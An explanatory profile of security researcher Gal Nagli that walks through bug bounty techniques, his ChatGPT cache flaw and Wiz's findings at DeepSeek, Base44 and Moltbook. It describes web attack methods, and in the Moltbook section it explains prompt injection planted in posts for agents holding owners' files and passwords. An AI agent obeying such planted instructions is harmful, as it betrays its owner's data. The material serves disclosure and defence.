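# Gal Nagli: from bug bounty hunter to Wiz Research

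## How did Gal Nagli enter security work?

Gal Nagli is an Israeli security researcher who looks for ways into companies' computer systems and reports them so the owners can close them. He earned more than a million dollars this way as an independent researcher, founded a small company called Shockwave, and has worked since 2024 at Wiz, a cloud security firm that Google now owns. In early 2025, he and his colleagues found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz used the case to argue that the real dangers in AI services often come from basic mistakes like this one, while public attention goes to futuristic threats. Nagli also leads the team behind Red Agent, an AI system that attacks Wiz's customers to find their weaknesses before criminals do, as he explained in Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter* (July 2026).

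### The forgotten server

Fennel & Row is an invented online furniture shop. Three years ago, one of its developers copied the customer database onto a rented cloud server to test a new checkout page. She gave the server a web address beginning with "test" and left the database without a password, since nobody else was going to use it. The checkout went live and the developer changed jobs, but the server kept running, and Fennel & Row has paid for it every month since without noticing.

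The shop's external attack surface is everything it has that a stranger can reach over the internet. It consists of the shop itself, the staff login page, the mail server and the test server, which is on nobody's list. The flaw in the test server is a misconfiguration, meaning that somebody set up the database software wrongly, though the software itself may be sound.

A stranger would find the server through reconnaissance, which means listing a target's domains, servers and open services before testing any of them. This includes passive methods, such as searching public logs of encryption certificates for old web addresses, and active ones, such as guessing likely names ("test", "dev", "staging") and checking which respond. The stranger then tries each machine's ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, so a response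 on any other port is worth investigating. Wiz's researchers followed this order with DeepSeek's systems, using techniques they described as "straightforward", and found its database within minutes. That makes it a little easier to believe Nagli's boast to Calcalist that he can usually judge within five minutes of hearing a company's name whether it will be easy or hard to break into.

If the stranger is honest, she needs to know whom to tell and whether Fennel & Row could sue her for having looked. A vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, is meant to settle both questions in advance. A typical policy, such as the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, states which systems and kinds of research it covers, how to send a report, and how long to wait before going public. The template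 also promises not to take legal action over research done in good faith, and CISA strongly encourages organisations to leave that wording unchanged. The US government's registry for .gov domains makes the same promise in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* and says it will treat good-faith research as authorised. Federal civilian agencies must have such a policy, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

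In a bug bounty programme, the organisation also pays outside researchers for valid reports, and generally pays more for worse flaws. Platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and YesWeHack run these programmes for companies and rank the researchers on leaderboards. In *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre, CERT/CC, advises companies to specify which kinds of report qualify for a bounty.

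That advice is awkward for Fennel & Row, because a company writes its list from the systems it knows about. If the list covers only the shop and the mobile app, it leaves out the one machine that is leaking customer records, and a researcher who tests that machine anyway gives up the reward and perhaps the legal promise. Some companies avoid this problem by inviting reports on anything that belongs to them. Others have no real programme. Nagli complained to Calcalist that some firms just ask researchers to send an email, and that many don't see why they need a structured programme that pays.

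### A life story with one witness

Nearly everything on record about Nagli's early years comes from Nagli himself. Two bounty platforms have interviewed him, Bugcrowd in Jordyn Jones's undated *Researcher Spotlight: Nagli* and YesWeHack in its *‘Collaboration helped me become successful’* (2024). Both platforms depend on researchers signing up, and both pieces end by encouraging readers to join, so neither platform had much reason to press him on details. The one press profile, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, shares its page with an interview of Wiz's marketing chief. The published description of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Getting Live Hacking Event Invites & Bug Bounty Collab with Nagli* (2023) covers recent hacks and competitions but not his background.

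Wiz's staff page for Nagli lists about twenty posts, starting with Wiz's *Scan for Good*, but its only biographical detail is his job title, Head of Threat Exposure. Fortune (2026) also used that title when it quoted him on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Calcalist calls him Head of Offensive Security. The difference could reflect a promotion or a loose translation.

The only source for Nagli's job dates is Stackforce's *Gal Nagli*, a talent-search site's copy of a professional profile. Nagli presumably wrote the original, but the copy deserves some caution because the site has added its own labels, such as "Most Likely To Switch", and a copy can become outdated. It lists his bounty earnings on HackerOne alone as over $2 million, while Calcalist reports more than $1 million in total.

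The early dates roughly match Nagli's interview with Bugcrowd. At the time, he had been hunting bugs for about two and a half years, had worked as an application security engineer for two, and was describing a 2022 full of live competitions. That places the interview around the turn of 2023, so he would have started in bounties in mid-2020 and taken his first job near the end of that year. Stackforce lists August 2020 and December 2020. The match suggests the dates were copied accurately, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Nagli is the source of both.

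### Turned down by Unit 8200

Nagli traces his interest in hacking to video games. He told YesWeHack that he played Counter-Strike, Combat Arms and MapleStory, and was curious about players who gained an advantage in ways the developers had not intended.

Many Israelis enter security work through the army, especially Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. It selects and trains technically gifted conscripts, and its veterans have founded many of the country's security companies. In an August 2026 article on Israeli security research teams, Calcalist described a shared military background as a defining feature of the sector. Unit 8200 rejected Nagli. He told Calcalist that he enlisted as a combat soldier instead, later commanded a checkpoint platoon in the Military Police, and then ran a Military Police detention centre.

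Bugcrowd describes Nagli's military service very differently. Jones writes in her introduction that he did his mandatory service at the "C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate", the branch that runs and defends the Israeli military's computer networks. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) She doesn't mention checkpoints or a detention centre, and Calcalist doesn't mention the directorate. Stackforce's copy of the profile lists no military service.

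Both accounts may be true if they describe successive postings. The directorate is separate from Unit 8200, so a rejection by the unit would not necessarily have kept him out of the directorate. Nagli told Bugcrowd about "moving to my final role in the military", so he held at least one earlier role. He also had enough time for more than one posting. He was 28 in July 2026, so he turned 18 in 2015 or 2016, and his first civilian job began in December 2020. Compulsory service for men at the time lasted a little under three years, and officers stayed longer. He may have served in combat, then in the Military Police, and finally at the directorate, but this order is a guess because no published account gives it.

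The gap matters because Calcalist describes him as reaching the top of the field on his own after the elite unit rejected him. A final posting in the branch that defends the army's networks would make that story somewhat less impressive, depending largely on what he did there. He may have had a desk job unrelated to security, and none of the accounts mentions any technical training from the army.

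The accounts do agree that Nagli took the Stanford lessons while in the army. He told Bugcrowd that he had studied on and off as a child but became serious only in that final military role, when he found CS253, Stanford's web security course. The slides and about 20 hours of lecture video are free online. The course covers how browsers keep one website from interfering with another and how attackers get around those protections, for instance by inserting their own code into a page that other people will open. Nagli found the course "pretty technical" but liked it. He gave Calcalist the same timing more than three years later.

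Nagli told Bugcrowd that web security drew him in because a beginner can choose a target and start investigating it without any prerequisites.

Nagli may well have taught himself to break into websites, but he seems to have been studying computer science formally during the same years. Stackforce's copy also lists a bachelor's degree in the subject at the Open University of Israel, from January 2018 to January 2023. If those dates are right, he was probably enrolled while still in the military, which is feasible because the university teaches largely at a distance. Neither Calcalist nor Bugcrowd mentions the degree.

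### One mistake, many systems

In the Bugcrowd interview, Nagli advised newcomers to concentrate on a small set of bugs and try them across many programmes. He worked in much the same way in his first two jobs.

The first was at Enso Security, an Israeli application security startup that later became part of the larger firm Snyk. Nagli told Calcalist that he was its first employee. According to Stackforce, he worked there from December 2020 to January 2022, assessing customers' applications and monitoring Enso's own product for flaws. He also built automated "black box" modules, which tested for particular weaknesses from the outside, without access to the code.

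One module dealt with subdomain takeovers. Suppose Fennel & Row runs a sale page on an outside hosting service and points a "sale" address at it. When the sale ends, the company cancels the hosting account but leaves the pointer in place. On some hosting services, anyone could then claim the abandoned name and publish whatever they liked under the shop's own address, where customers would trust it. A program can check thousands of companies for this weakness by looking for addresses that lead to the host's "no such site" page. In the YesWeHack interview, Nagli said a lot of these takeovers were by then getting fixed, and he recommended manual work behind the login page instead. Another Enso module looked for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch something for them, often from an internal system that outsiders can't reach directly.

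In January 2022 Nagli moved to Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, as a senior product security engineer. He joined the root cause analysis team, where he handled flaws that outside researchers had reported for bounties and flaws found by static analysis, in which software reads code without running it. Salesforce had launched its bounty programme in 2015, early for a company of its kind. In its account of the programme's 2024 results, it put its total investment at more than $23 million.

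When a researcher reported a flaw, Nagli's task, according to the profile, was to write checks that would find the same mistake elsewhere in the company.

At Fennel & Row, a researcher might report the test server, and the company would shut it down. An engineer in Nagli's position would then define the flaw in terms a program can test: a machine at one of the company's addresses accepts a database connection and answers a query without requiring a password. She would write this up as a signature, a description precise enough for automatic matching, and run it against every address the company owns. It might turn up two more open databases, one of them at a small firm that Fennel & Row bought last year. She could also write a check that searches the code for the setting that turns the password off, to catch the next such server before it goes online.

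A signature finds only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, and only in roughly their original form. If the engineer makes it too broad, it will also flag machines that are meant to be publicly accessible. How well Nagli's checks worked is unknown. In the profile, he credits them with reducing risk across most of Salesforce's core applications and major acquisitions, which is a lot for nine months, but he doesn't say how many flaws they caught.

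A bounty hunter can run the same kind of check from outside, but has to piece together a list of the company's systems by reconnaissance, whereas Salesforce could show Nagli its code and machines. During 2022 Nagli had a salaried job at Salesforce and, on the side, ran his own automation, which searched other companies' systems and alerted him when it found something. In October he left Salesforce to build a company, Shockwave, on that automation.

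## How did bug bounty hunting lead to a company and then to Wiz?

Even after starting Shockwave, Nagli told Bugcrowd that he considered himself a part-time hacker, although he checked Slack, a workplace chat app, all day for alerts from his automation.

### How the automation worked

Nagli describes his system only loosely in interviews, but many bounty hunters build similar systems, which catch flaws like Fennel & Row's abandoned sale page. A hunter picks companies whose programmes allow testing and uses reconnaissance to list everything each company has on the internet. For Fennel & Row, the furniture shop, the list might contain forty addresses, including the "sale" address that points to an outside host. The hunter's system saves the list and rebuilds it every few hours.

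The system discards the entries that match the old list, which are most of the new one, and keeps the changes, such as a new address, a newly open port or a page that no longer requires a password. When the host's "no such site" message replaces the pictures of sofas at the "sale" address, the system runs a series of tests for known mistakes. The takeover test matches, and the system alerts the hunter.

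She still has to check it by hand. Some hosts show the same message for a site that its owner has only switched off, and some won't give an abandoned name to a new customer. So she opens an account with the host, claims the name, puts up a harmless page and confirms that it appears under Fennel & Row's address. Then she quickly writes to the company, because programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw and other hunters run similar systems.

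The repetition matters because, as Nagli told Calcalist, changing a setting today can create a vulnerability tomorrow. He told YesWeHack that his favourite find was a company portal that suddenly came online containing years of development data and internal communications.

A ready-made list of servers is especially valuable when a new flaw becomes public, because a hunter can start testing them at once. In December 2021, a flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to write their logs. If an attacker could get a program to log certain text, for instance by typing it into a search box, the server would fetch code from an address in that text and run it. A hunter can test for this by sending a harmless version with an address she controls and seeing which servers contact it. Nagli told Bugcrowd that his automation picked up pace after Log4j and brought him "some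 nice bounties", though he gave no figure.

### Behind the login page

Nagli told YesWeHack that some automated finds were becoming scarce, including subdomain takeovers at Heroku, a hosting service, and Route 53, Amazon's service for directing web addresses. He credited the vendors with the fixes, which explains why these bugs can disappear so quickly. If a host makes new customers prove they control an address before connecting it, Fennel & Row's leftover pointer becomes harmless, and so do those of the host's other customers.

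No vendor can do the same for the code behind a company's login page, since each company writes its own. Nagli preferred to hunt there because this code changes constantly and its developers don't know every detail of security. He particularly recommended services where accounts are hard to get. For example, a hunter whose own bank runs a bounty programme can test pages that most other hunters can't see.

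He followed this advice in June 2025, when he was already at Wiz. He and two other researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, looked for flaws in websites connected with Formula 1. One belonged to the FIA, the governing body of international motorsport. Drivers use it to apply for a grade, from bronze to platinum, that helps organisers balance teams in races outside Formula 1. Anyone could register on the site.

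Carroll's *Hacking Formula 1* (2025) describes how the three made an ordinary account and updated its profile. The server's reply included a field they hadn't filled in, "roles". They searched the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, and found that one possible role was administrator. They then sent the profile update again with that role added, and the server accepted it. Programmers call this flaw mass assignment, in which the server saves whatever fields a user sends, including fields the form never offered.

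After logging in again, the researchers could open the administrators' dashboard. In one driver's profile they saw a passport, a phone number and a password hash (a scrambled form of the password), and they could also read officials' comments on drivers. Carroll writes that they stopped when they saw that they could access Max Verstappen's passport, and that they deleted all the data. They told the FIA on 3 June. It took the site offline that day and told them a week later that it had fixed the flaw. When the three went public in October, Autosport's *Hackers gained access to FIA data, including Verstappen's passport* reported that the FIA had confirmed the access. According to PlanetF1's *FIA responds as shock security hack targets Verstappen’s private info*, it took them ten minutes to find a way in.

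In Calcalist, Nagli says that "simply pressing Enter on the keyboard" gave access to people's licences. That understates the work in Carroll's account, which included reading the site's code and guessing the right format for a request. A scanner looking for abandoned addresses would have seen only a working login page. Nagli may have been simplifying, or the translation may have lost something. He could also have meant another flaw, since Carroll's post is the first of three on Formula 1.

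### Partners and prizes

Nagli usually credits other people for part of his success. He told YesWeHack that he realised he couldn't be the best at hacking every kind of product, so he looked for specialists and brought them leads. This approach suits him because his automation finds leads in all sorts of software.

One partner was Justin Gardner. Nagli told Bugcrowd that he admired Gardner for finding bugs in everything from websites to hardware. In December 2023 the two discussed recent finds on Gardner's show, the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast. One involved a backup file in a web application, which can be a serious leak if it contains the application's code or passwords. Others came from Swagger files, which can show an attacker what requests a server accepts.

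Hunters also meet at live hacking events, where a company invites selected researchers to attack its systems over a short period and pays for the flaws they find. Nagli flew to seven in 2022: Dubai, Paris, Denver, Austin, Las Vegas, Singapore and Barcelona. The copy of his profile at Stackforce lists a win that year at Bugcrowd's event in Las Vegas, where the target was the jobs site Indeed, and "best bug" awards at T-Mobile's events in 2023 and 2024. The profile also lists more than five top-five finishes at HackerOne's events and two "Exterminator" awards, which go to whoever finds the most critical flaw.

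Nagli told Calcalist that he and three others once shared a $125,000 prize in Las Vegas. He didn't name the year or the company. It may have been the Indeed event, but Las Vegas hosts many hacking competitions. According to YesWeHack, he has also presented research at DEF CON, a large hacker conference held there every year.

Bounty income is uneven. Nagli told Bugcrowd that it was stressful to have a good month or quarter and then see the leaderboards reset, and that "dry" periods could be mentally hard. He coped partly by reminding himself that the scores were arbitrary numbers. He also lived on his salary and saved the bounties, which presumably made it easier to start a company without investors.

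His reported totals, over $1 million in Calcalist and over $2 million in the profile, don't necessarily conflict. Nagli seems to have been using the lower figure as a threshold, since he told Calcalist that only about 30 people in history had passed it. He can't have earned the difference after the Calcalist interview, because the profile copy, judging by the length of service it gives for his current job, dates from spring 2026, a few months before that interview.

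That number looks out of date. Paganini (2023), in *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*, reported HackerOne's announcement that thirty hackers had each earned more than a million dollars on its platform, and that one of them had earned more than four million. If Nagli's figure came from this announcement, it was nearly three years old when he used it and covered only one platform.

The ranking has a similar problem. According to Calcalist, Nagli was among the top five researchers "in the world", but the profile places him in the top five on HackerOne's all-time leaderboard and in the top 20 on Bugcrowd's. The claim therefore seems to rest on one company's list, and neither source dates the ranking. An all-time list also counts past work, whether or not the researcher is still active. HackerOne's leaderboard now separates individual researchers from AI-powered collectives, so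 anyone citing a current rank would need to specify which group it covers. The profile is good evidence that Nagli was very successful on HackerOne, but it doesn't establish that he was one of the top five researchers in the world.

### The ChatGPT caching flaw

Nagli's best-known find from before he joined Wiz earned him no bounty. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, he was studying how it logged people in. After each login, the user's browser requested session data from OpenAI's server: a name, an email address, a picture and an access token, which is a string of characters that proves the user's identity to the server. Anyone with a copy of the token could take over the account.

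Large websites often put a caching server between the public and their main servers. It stores copies of files that are the same for everyone, such as the stylesheets that set a page's fonts and colours, so the main servers don't have to send them each time. Stylesheet addresses end in ".css". Nagli found that if he added a made-up stylesheet name to the address for session data, the main servers still returned the session data, but the caching server treated the response as a stylesheet and stored it.

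An attacker would send this doctored link to someone logged in to ChatGPT. When the victim opened it, their session data went into the cache, and the attacker could then open the same link and collect the token. Security researchers call this web cache deception. Arghire's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* described it as a critical bug that could expose users' names, emails and access tokens. Nagli wrote on Twitter that an attacker could also have viewed the victim's chat history and billing information.

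Voicebot's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Security Vulnerability That Caused Extended Downtime* reported that OpenAI issued a first patch within 45 minutes of Nagli's message and a second within 90. OpenAI's remedy was to configure the caching server not to store anything that matched a pattern for the session address.

It wasn't enough, because Ayoub Fathi, another security researcher, found that he could put encoded line-break characters before the fake stylesheet name and get a private response into the cache again. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*, quotes his first example, which exposed the titles of a victim's conversations. Fathi then got past the fix for Nagli's original flaw as well, with a bypass that worked on all of ChatGPT's APIs, the interfaces the site uses to fetch its data. An attacker could again read full chats. Fathi worked with OpenAI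 on a more thorough fix.

A related flaw became public in February 2024. Sublimetechie, in *ChatGPT Account Takeover*, credits it to a researcher at Harel Security Research. This time the caching server had a rule to store anything under the "/share/" part of the site. The researcher wrote an address that began with "/share/" and continued with encoded instructions to go back up and across to the session data. The caching server applied its rule to the address as written, while OpenAI's server followed the instructions and returned the victim's token. As in the earlier case, the flaw arose because two servers interpreted the same address differently, so blocking only the address Nagli reported was always likely to leave gaps.

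Neither Nagli nor Fathi received a reward, because OpenAI had no bounty programme. Nagli criticised this, though he praised the speed of the response.

Voicebot also mistakenly blamed the flaw Nagli found for ChatGPT's outage on 20 March. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the outage to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch stored user data. The servers reused their connections to the data store. If they cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could stay in the connection and go to the next user. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a change that caused a surge in cancellations, and some people began to see the titles of strangers' chats. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

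That leak didn't require an attacker or a doctored link. The dates don't fit either, since Nagli posted on 24 March that he had reported his flaw only a few hours earlier. The mistake was easy to make because both bugs involved caches and exposed private data, and OpenAI published its explanation on the same day as Nagli's post.

### From Shockwave to Wiz

News reports on the ChatGPT flaw described Nagli as the founder of Shockwave, which was a few months old at the time. A startup directory's entry, *Shockwave Security · raw details*, gives the founding year as 2023 instead of 2022, possibly because he first had a product to sell in 2023.

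Shockwave sold companies much the same search that Nagli had been running for bounties. The directory lists a scanner for DNS (the system that matches web addresses to machines), a web scanner built from separate test modules, continuous monitoring and notifications. These closely match the steps of the bounty method. Nagli's profile also describes a plan to let customers manage their bounty programmes and penetration tests (attacks they have authorised) in the same place.

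A service like this could be more useful to Fennel & Row than a bounty programme, because it starts by finding out what the company owns and could therefore find the forgotten test server. The danger is false alarms, because the customer's staff have to investigate every one. Nagli's profile says the service will eliminate them by sending concrete, detailed reports, but it doesn't give an error rate.

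The directory credits Shockwave with finding more than 5,000 security issues and helping more than 500 companies, but doesn't explain what counts as help. Nagli told Calcalist that he built the company without outside investment. Five hundred paying customers would be a lot for a young company like that, so the total may include companies that only received a report from him. He told YesWeHack that running the business meant sales calls, legal work and contracts, which he found "pretty challenging" but also fun.

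Nagli told Calcalist that he met Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak through the company and that it "turned out to be a great fit". He didn't say when they met or who approached whom. He joined Wiz in August 2024.

His profile says that Shockwave was "acquihired", which usually means a buyer wants a company's people more than its product. The directory says Wiz acquired Shockwave in July 2024 and that Shockwave closed as a result. But Calcalist's *Wiz acquires Dazz for $450 million to strengthen AI-driven cloud security*, published that November, called Dazz Wiz's third acquisition in twelve months, after Raftt and Gem Security. If Wiz had also bought Shockwave in July, Dazz would have been the fourth.

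Wiz doesn't seem to have announced a deal. Most likely it hired Nagli and either took over what little there was of the company or let him wind it down, which Calcalist didn't consider an acquisition. If Wiz paid anything for the company, the amount isn't public. Nagli told Calcalist in 2026 that he now hunts for bugs mainly through Wiz.

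## What has Nagli found in AI companies' systems at Wiz?

At Wiz, Nagli still looks for things that companies have left open to the internet, now as a salaried employee, and he writes about some of them on the company's blog. Wiz's research page lists him under "Threat Exposure", a term it doesn't define, and he is the only one of more than forty people there with that label. Raaz Herzberg, Wiz's marketing chief, told Calcalist that Nagli approaches every customer "exactly like an external attacker", with no view from the inside.

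His title has changed. Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity*, written soon after the DeepSeek finding, called him an "external exposure researcher". By February 2026 he was head of threat exposure, according to Calcalist's *The revolutionary AI social network is largely humans operating fleets of bots*. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* also used the later title, Head of Offensive Security, so it probably wasn't a loose translation by Calcalist. Wiz probably promoted him or renamed the job without updating the staff page.

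### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's App Store and set off a fall in American technology shares (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). The attention prompted Wiz's researchers to check what outsiders could access in DeepSeek's systems.

They found about 30 subdomains, most of which DeepSeek meant to be public, such as those for the chatbot and a status page. They also found two unusual open ports, 8123 and 9000. One of the addresses began with "dev", the kind of name a stranger would guess at Fennel & Row. The ports led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store logs and search them quickly. It had a web page for running queries and didn't ask for a password.

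The researchers requested a list of the tables. According to Wiz, one table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. An attacker would have had full control of the database. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read other files on the server, though Wiz didn't test that.

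DeepSeek closed the database promptly after hearing from Wiz, which published its findings on 29 January. Wiz gave no hour-by-hour timeline, and DeepSeek didn't respond when Communications of the ACM asked for comment, so it's unclear how long the database was open or whether anyone else copied it first. The oldest log entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek could have deleted earlier entries or opened the ports later.

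### Base44's private applications

Base44 is a vibe coding platform, where customers describe an application and an AI model builds it. Wiz examined it in July 2025, shortly after the website-building company Wix bought it.

Suppose Fennel & Row had used Base44 to make a staff application for holiday requests and questions about pay. The shop chose the strictest setting, which admitted only invited people who logged in through the company's single sign-on, the central login its staff used for everything. An outsider could still have got in with the application's identifier, which was visible in its web address.

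Wiz found only about five subdomains at Base44, none promising. Then the researchers received an alert about two public pages of Swagger documentation. The pages listed a request that registered a new user and another that confirmed the user's email address with a one-time code. Neither required a login, and the server didn't check whether the application was private. The researchers registered for an application they didn't own, confirmed their address and logged in through the normal page.

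Wiz calls this a misconfiguration, but the fix was to make the server check an application's privacy setting before registering anyone, which sounds more like a code change. The flaw resembles the one Nagli had helped find at the FIA a month earlier, where the server also accepted a request it should have refused.

Because the mistake was in the platform, an application could be open even if the customer had made no errors. Wiz confirmed the bypass on several companies' applications, including internal chatbots and human resources tools. It reported the flaw on 9 July, verified the fix the next day and went public on 29 July. Wiz writes that Wix found no sign of past abuse. In its own statement, printed in the same post, Wix was more cautious, saying it had found no evidence "so far" and was still investigating.

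### Moltbook's missing rules

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post while people watch, opened in late January 2026. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for their owners, and many of those on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written any of the site's code.

The site kept its data with Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders. Supabase lets a website send every visitor's browser a key, which anyone can read in the page's code. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, this is safe if the owner has set up row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. At Fennel & Row, one rule might let a customer see only her own orders. With such rules in place, the key does little more than identify the project. Moltbook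 had none, so the key gave access to the whole database.

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including access tokens that would let someone impersonate any of 1.5 million agents. The records also included about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake put those accounts at risk too.

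Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the flaw at 22:06. Moltbook closed the tables of agents and owners at 23:29, then those holding messages and votes at 00:13. At 00:31 the researchers found they could still change public posts, and Moltbook stopped that at 00:44. At 00:50 they found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up early for a planned developer product. Moltbook closed those at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. It seems to have locked tables as Wiz named them, though it could have blocked all access and then reopened what the site needed.

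Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, found the same flaw independently. 404 Media reported the exposure in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Wiz credits O'Reilly at the end of its post but claims to be the first to publish the full extent of the exposure. O'Reilly told Gizmodo, in *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, that Schlicht had said he would have AI try to fix the problem and had later stopped replying.

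O'Reilly also worried about the tokens, because locking the database would not stop anyone who had already copied them from using them. Replacing the tokens would shut out every agent, and Moltbook might have no way to send out new ones. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook reset all the tokens when it came back online on 3 February, after about 44 hours offline, and that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

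### Eighty-eight agents per person

The most quoted number from the Moltbook investigation is 88 agents per human owner. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners. Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

One of those fleets was his own. On 31 January he posted on X that his agent had just registered 500,000 accounts, as proof that Moltbook did not limit sign-ups. NDTV reproduced the post. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) puts the number at a million. Nagli may have registered more accounts later, or the larger figure may come from his remark to Nolan, reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026), that he could register a million agents in minutes.

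Wiz's post doesn't mention these accounts. Nagli announced them on the day Wiz reported the flaw, so they were probably in the 1.5 million unless Moltbook had already removed them. The ratio falls to about 59 to 1 without 500,000 of them, and to about 29 to 1 without a million.

The count of owners may be a bigger problem. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that people had verified only a little over 16,000 agents, by posting on Twitter to claim them. That is suspiciously close to the count of 17,000 owners. If Moltbook recorded an owner only when somebody claimed an agent, those owners had roughly one agent each, and nearly 1.5 million agents had no recorded owner. Scripts probably created most of the unclaimed agents, but the database wouldn't show whether fifty people ran the scripts or fifty thousand, so the average of 88 agents per owner would mean very little.

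Counts of active agents are much lower. Li found 55,932 agents that had posted in the first two weeks and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner if both counts cover the same agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by October, some 12% of those registered. They take the 88 to 1 figure from Wiz, so their paper isn't independent support for it.

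How much people steered the posts is a separate question, since someone with many bots can leave the writing to them. Li tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. The method is shaky, because Li's main check on it is which agents came back first after the shutdown, and the paper gives two contradictory answers. Li also warns that errors may remain because the work was done in under three weeks. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says the volume of posts made it plausible that bots had generated much of the site.

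Nagli was right that the number of registered agents was meaningless, as he proved by inflating it himself. The evidence for how many people ran the agents is much weaker.

### Are basic mistakes the real danger?

In its post on the DeepSeek case, Wiz argued that "the real dangers often come from basic risks", not from futuristic threats. Nolan's 2025 article attributes this argument to Wiz and not to Nagli personally, but Nagli has made similar points under his own name. He told Nolan in 2026 that Moltbook's flaw was "a very simple exposure" and that Wiz had found it in many other vibe-coded applications. In the Base44 post, Wiz also ranked weak login checks as a more immediate risk than attacks on AI models themselves.

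The three cases do support part of this. The companies had very different products, and each made a mistake that had little to do with AI. At DeepSeek and Moltbook, the researchers found the opening within minutes and didn't need to know how a language model works. If an AI company has left its users' chats exposed on an open port, it should probably fix that before worrying about rogue models.

But three cases can't show how common such mistakes are. Wiz looked at DeepSeek and Moltbook because they were suddenly famous, and companies seldom publish posts about finding nothing. A better test would be to check, say, 200 AI companies chosen in advance and report how many had an open database. Wiz also sells tools for finding exposed systems, so it has a commercial reason to stress this risk.

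The cases also can't show that other AI risks are smaller. A search for open ports and badly protected data won't reveal whether a model can be talked into helping a criminal or has learned to deceive its developers. And Wiz doesn't report that anyone was harmed in any of the three cases. It describes what an attacker could have done, which is also how people argue about futuristic threats. But people do know how to fix the basic risks.

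Moltbook also fits the argument poorly, because much of the danger there came from AI. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that anyone who could edit Moltbook's posts could plant such instructions for agents with access to their owners' files and passwords. O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker could also put them in an agent's own past posts, which the agent would probably trust.

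The lack of database rules would have made that attack much easier to spread, but adding them doesn't make the agents safe, because an attacker can still register an agent and post the instructions in the ordinary way. Simon Willison, a British software developer, warned on his blog about agents that can see private data, read untrusted text and send messages out, and an agent on a perfectly configured site may still do all three.

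Wiz's sentence dates from January 2025, and the word "often" allows for such cases. In July 2026 Nagli told Calcalist that the era of AI independently attacking systems had already begun, which might well have counted as a futuristic threat eighteen months earlier.

### Testing without an invitation

Wiz's customers agree to let Nagli's team attack their systems. Nothing in Wiz's posts suggests that DeepSeek, Base44 or Moltbook had agreed before the researchers started. If the researchers had waited for permission, all three systems might have stayed vulnerable until a malicious attacker found them. But researchers working without permission have to decide for themselves how far to go, and Wiz tends to describe its own choices favorably.

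Wiz says its researchers ran no intrusive queries on DeepSeek's systems "beyond enumeration", meaning that they only listed what was there. But they almost certainly had to read at least a few log entries to know that the logs contained users' chats. That is a small intrusion, and probably a necessary one for DeepSeek to understand how serious the problem was.

The Base44 test went further, because the researchers bypassed the login on private applications belonging to several companies. Wiz warned a couple of its customers that were affected, but doesn't say whether it asked anyone's permission before the test. It could have proved the flaw just as well by building its own private application and breaking into that, though this might have impressed readers less.

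Wiz calls its review of Moltbook "non-intrusive" and says the researchers were browsing like normal users, but they read other people's private messages, which normal users don't do. They also replaced the text of an existing post with a note that gave Nagli's username and called the change a disclosure test. Moltbook blocked editing before they could restore the original, and its team deleted the note a few hours later. Wiz doesn't say whose post it was. The researchers could have demonstrated the same thing on a post by one of Nagli's own agents, without risking a stranger's writing.

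The test had some justification. It was clearly labelled, and it revealed a hole that two rounds of fixes had missed. By then Moltbook had known about the investigation for more than two hours and was working with Wiz on repairs, so the researchers were closer to having permission than they had been with DeepSeek. Wiz also says it deleted all the data it had accessed.

The mass registration is harder to defend. A few thousand accounts would have shown that Moltbook had no effective limit on sign-ups. Nagli created at least half a million, which put needless load on somebody else's website and made the number Wiz was about to publicise less reliable.

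## How has AI changed Nagli's work and views?

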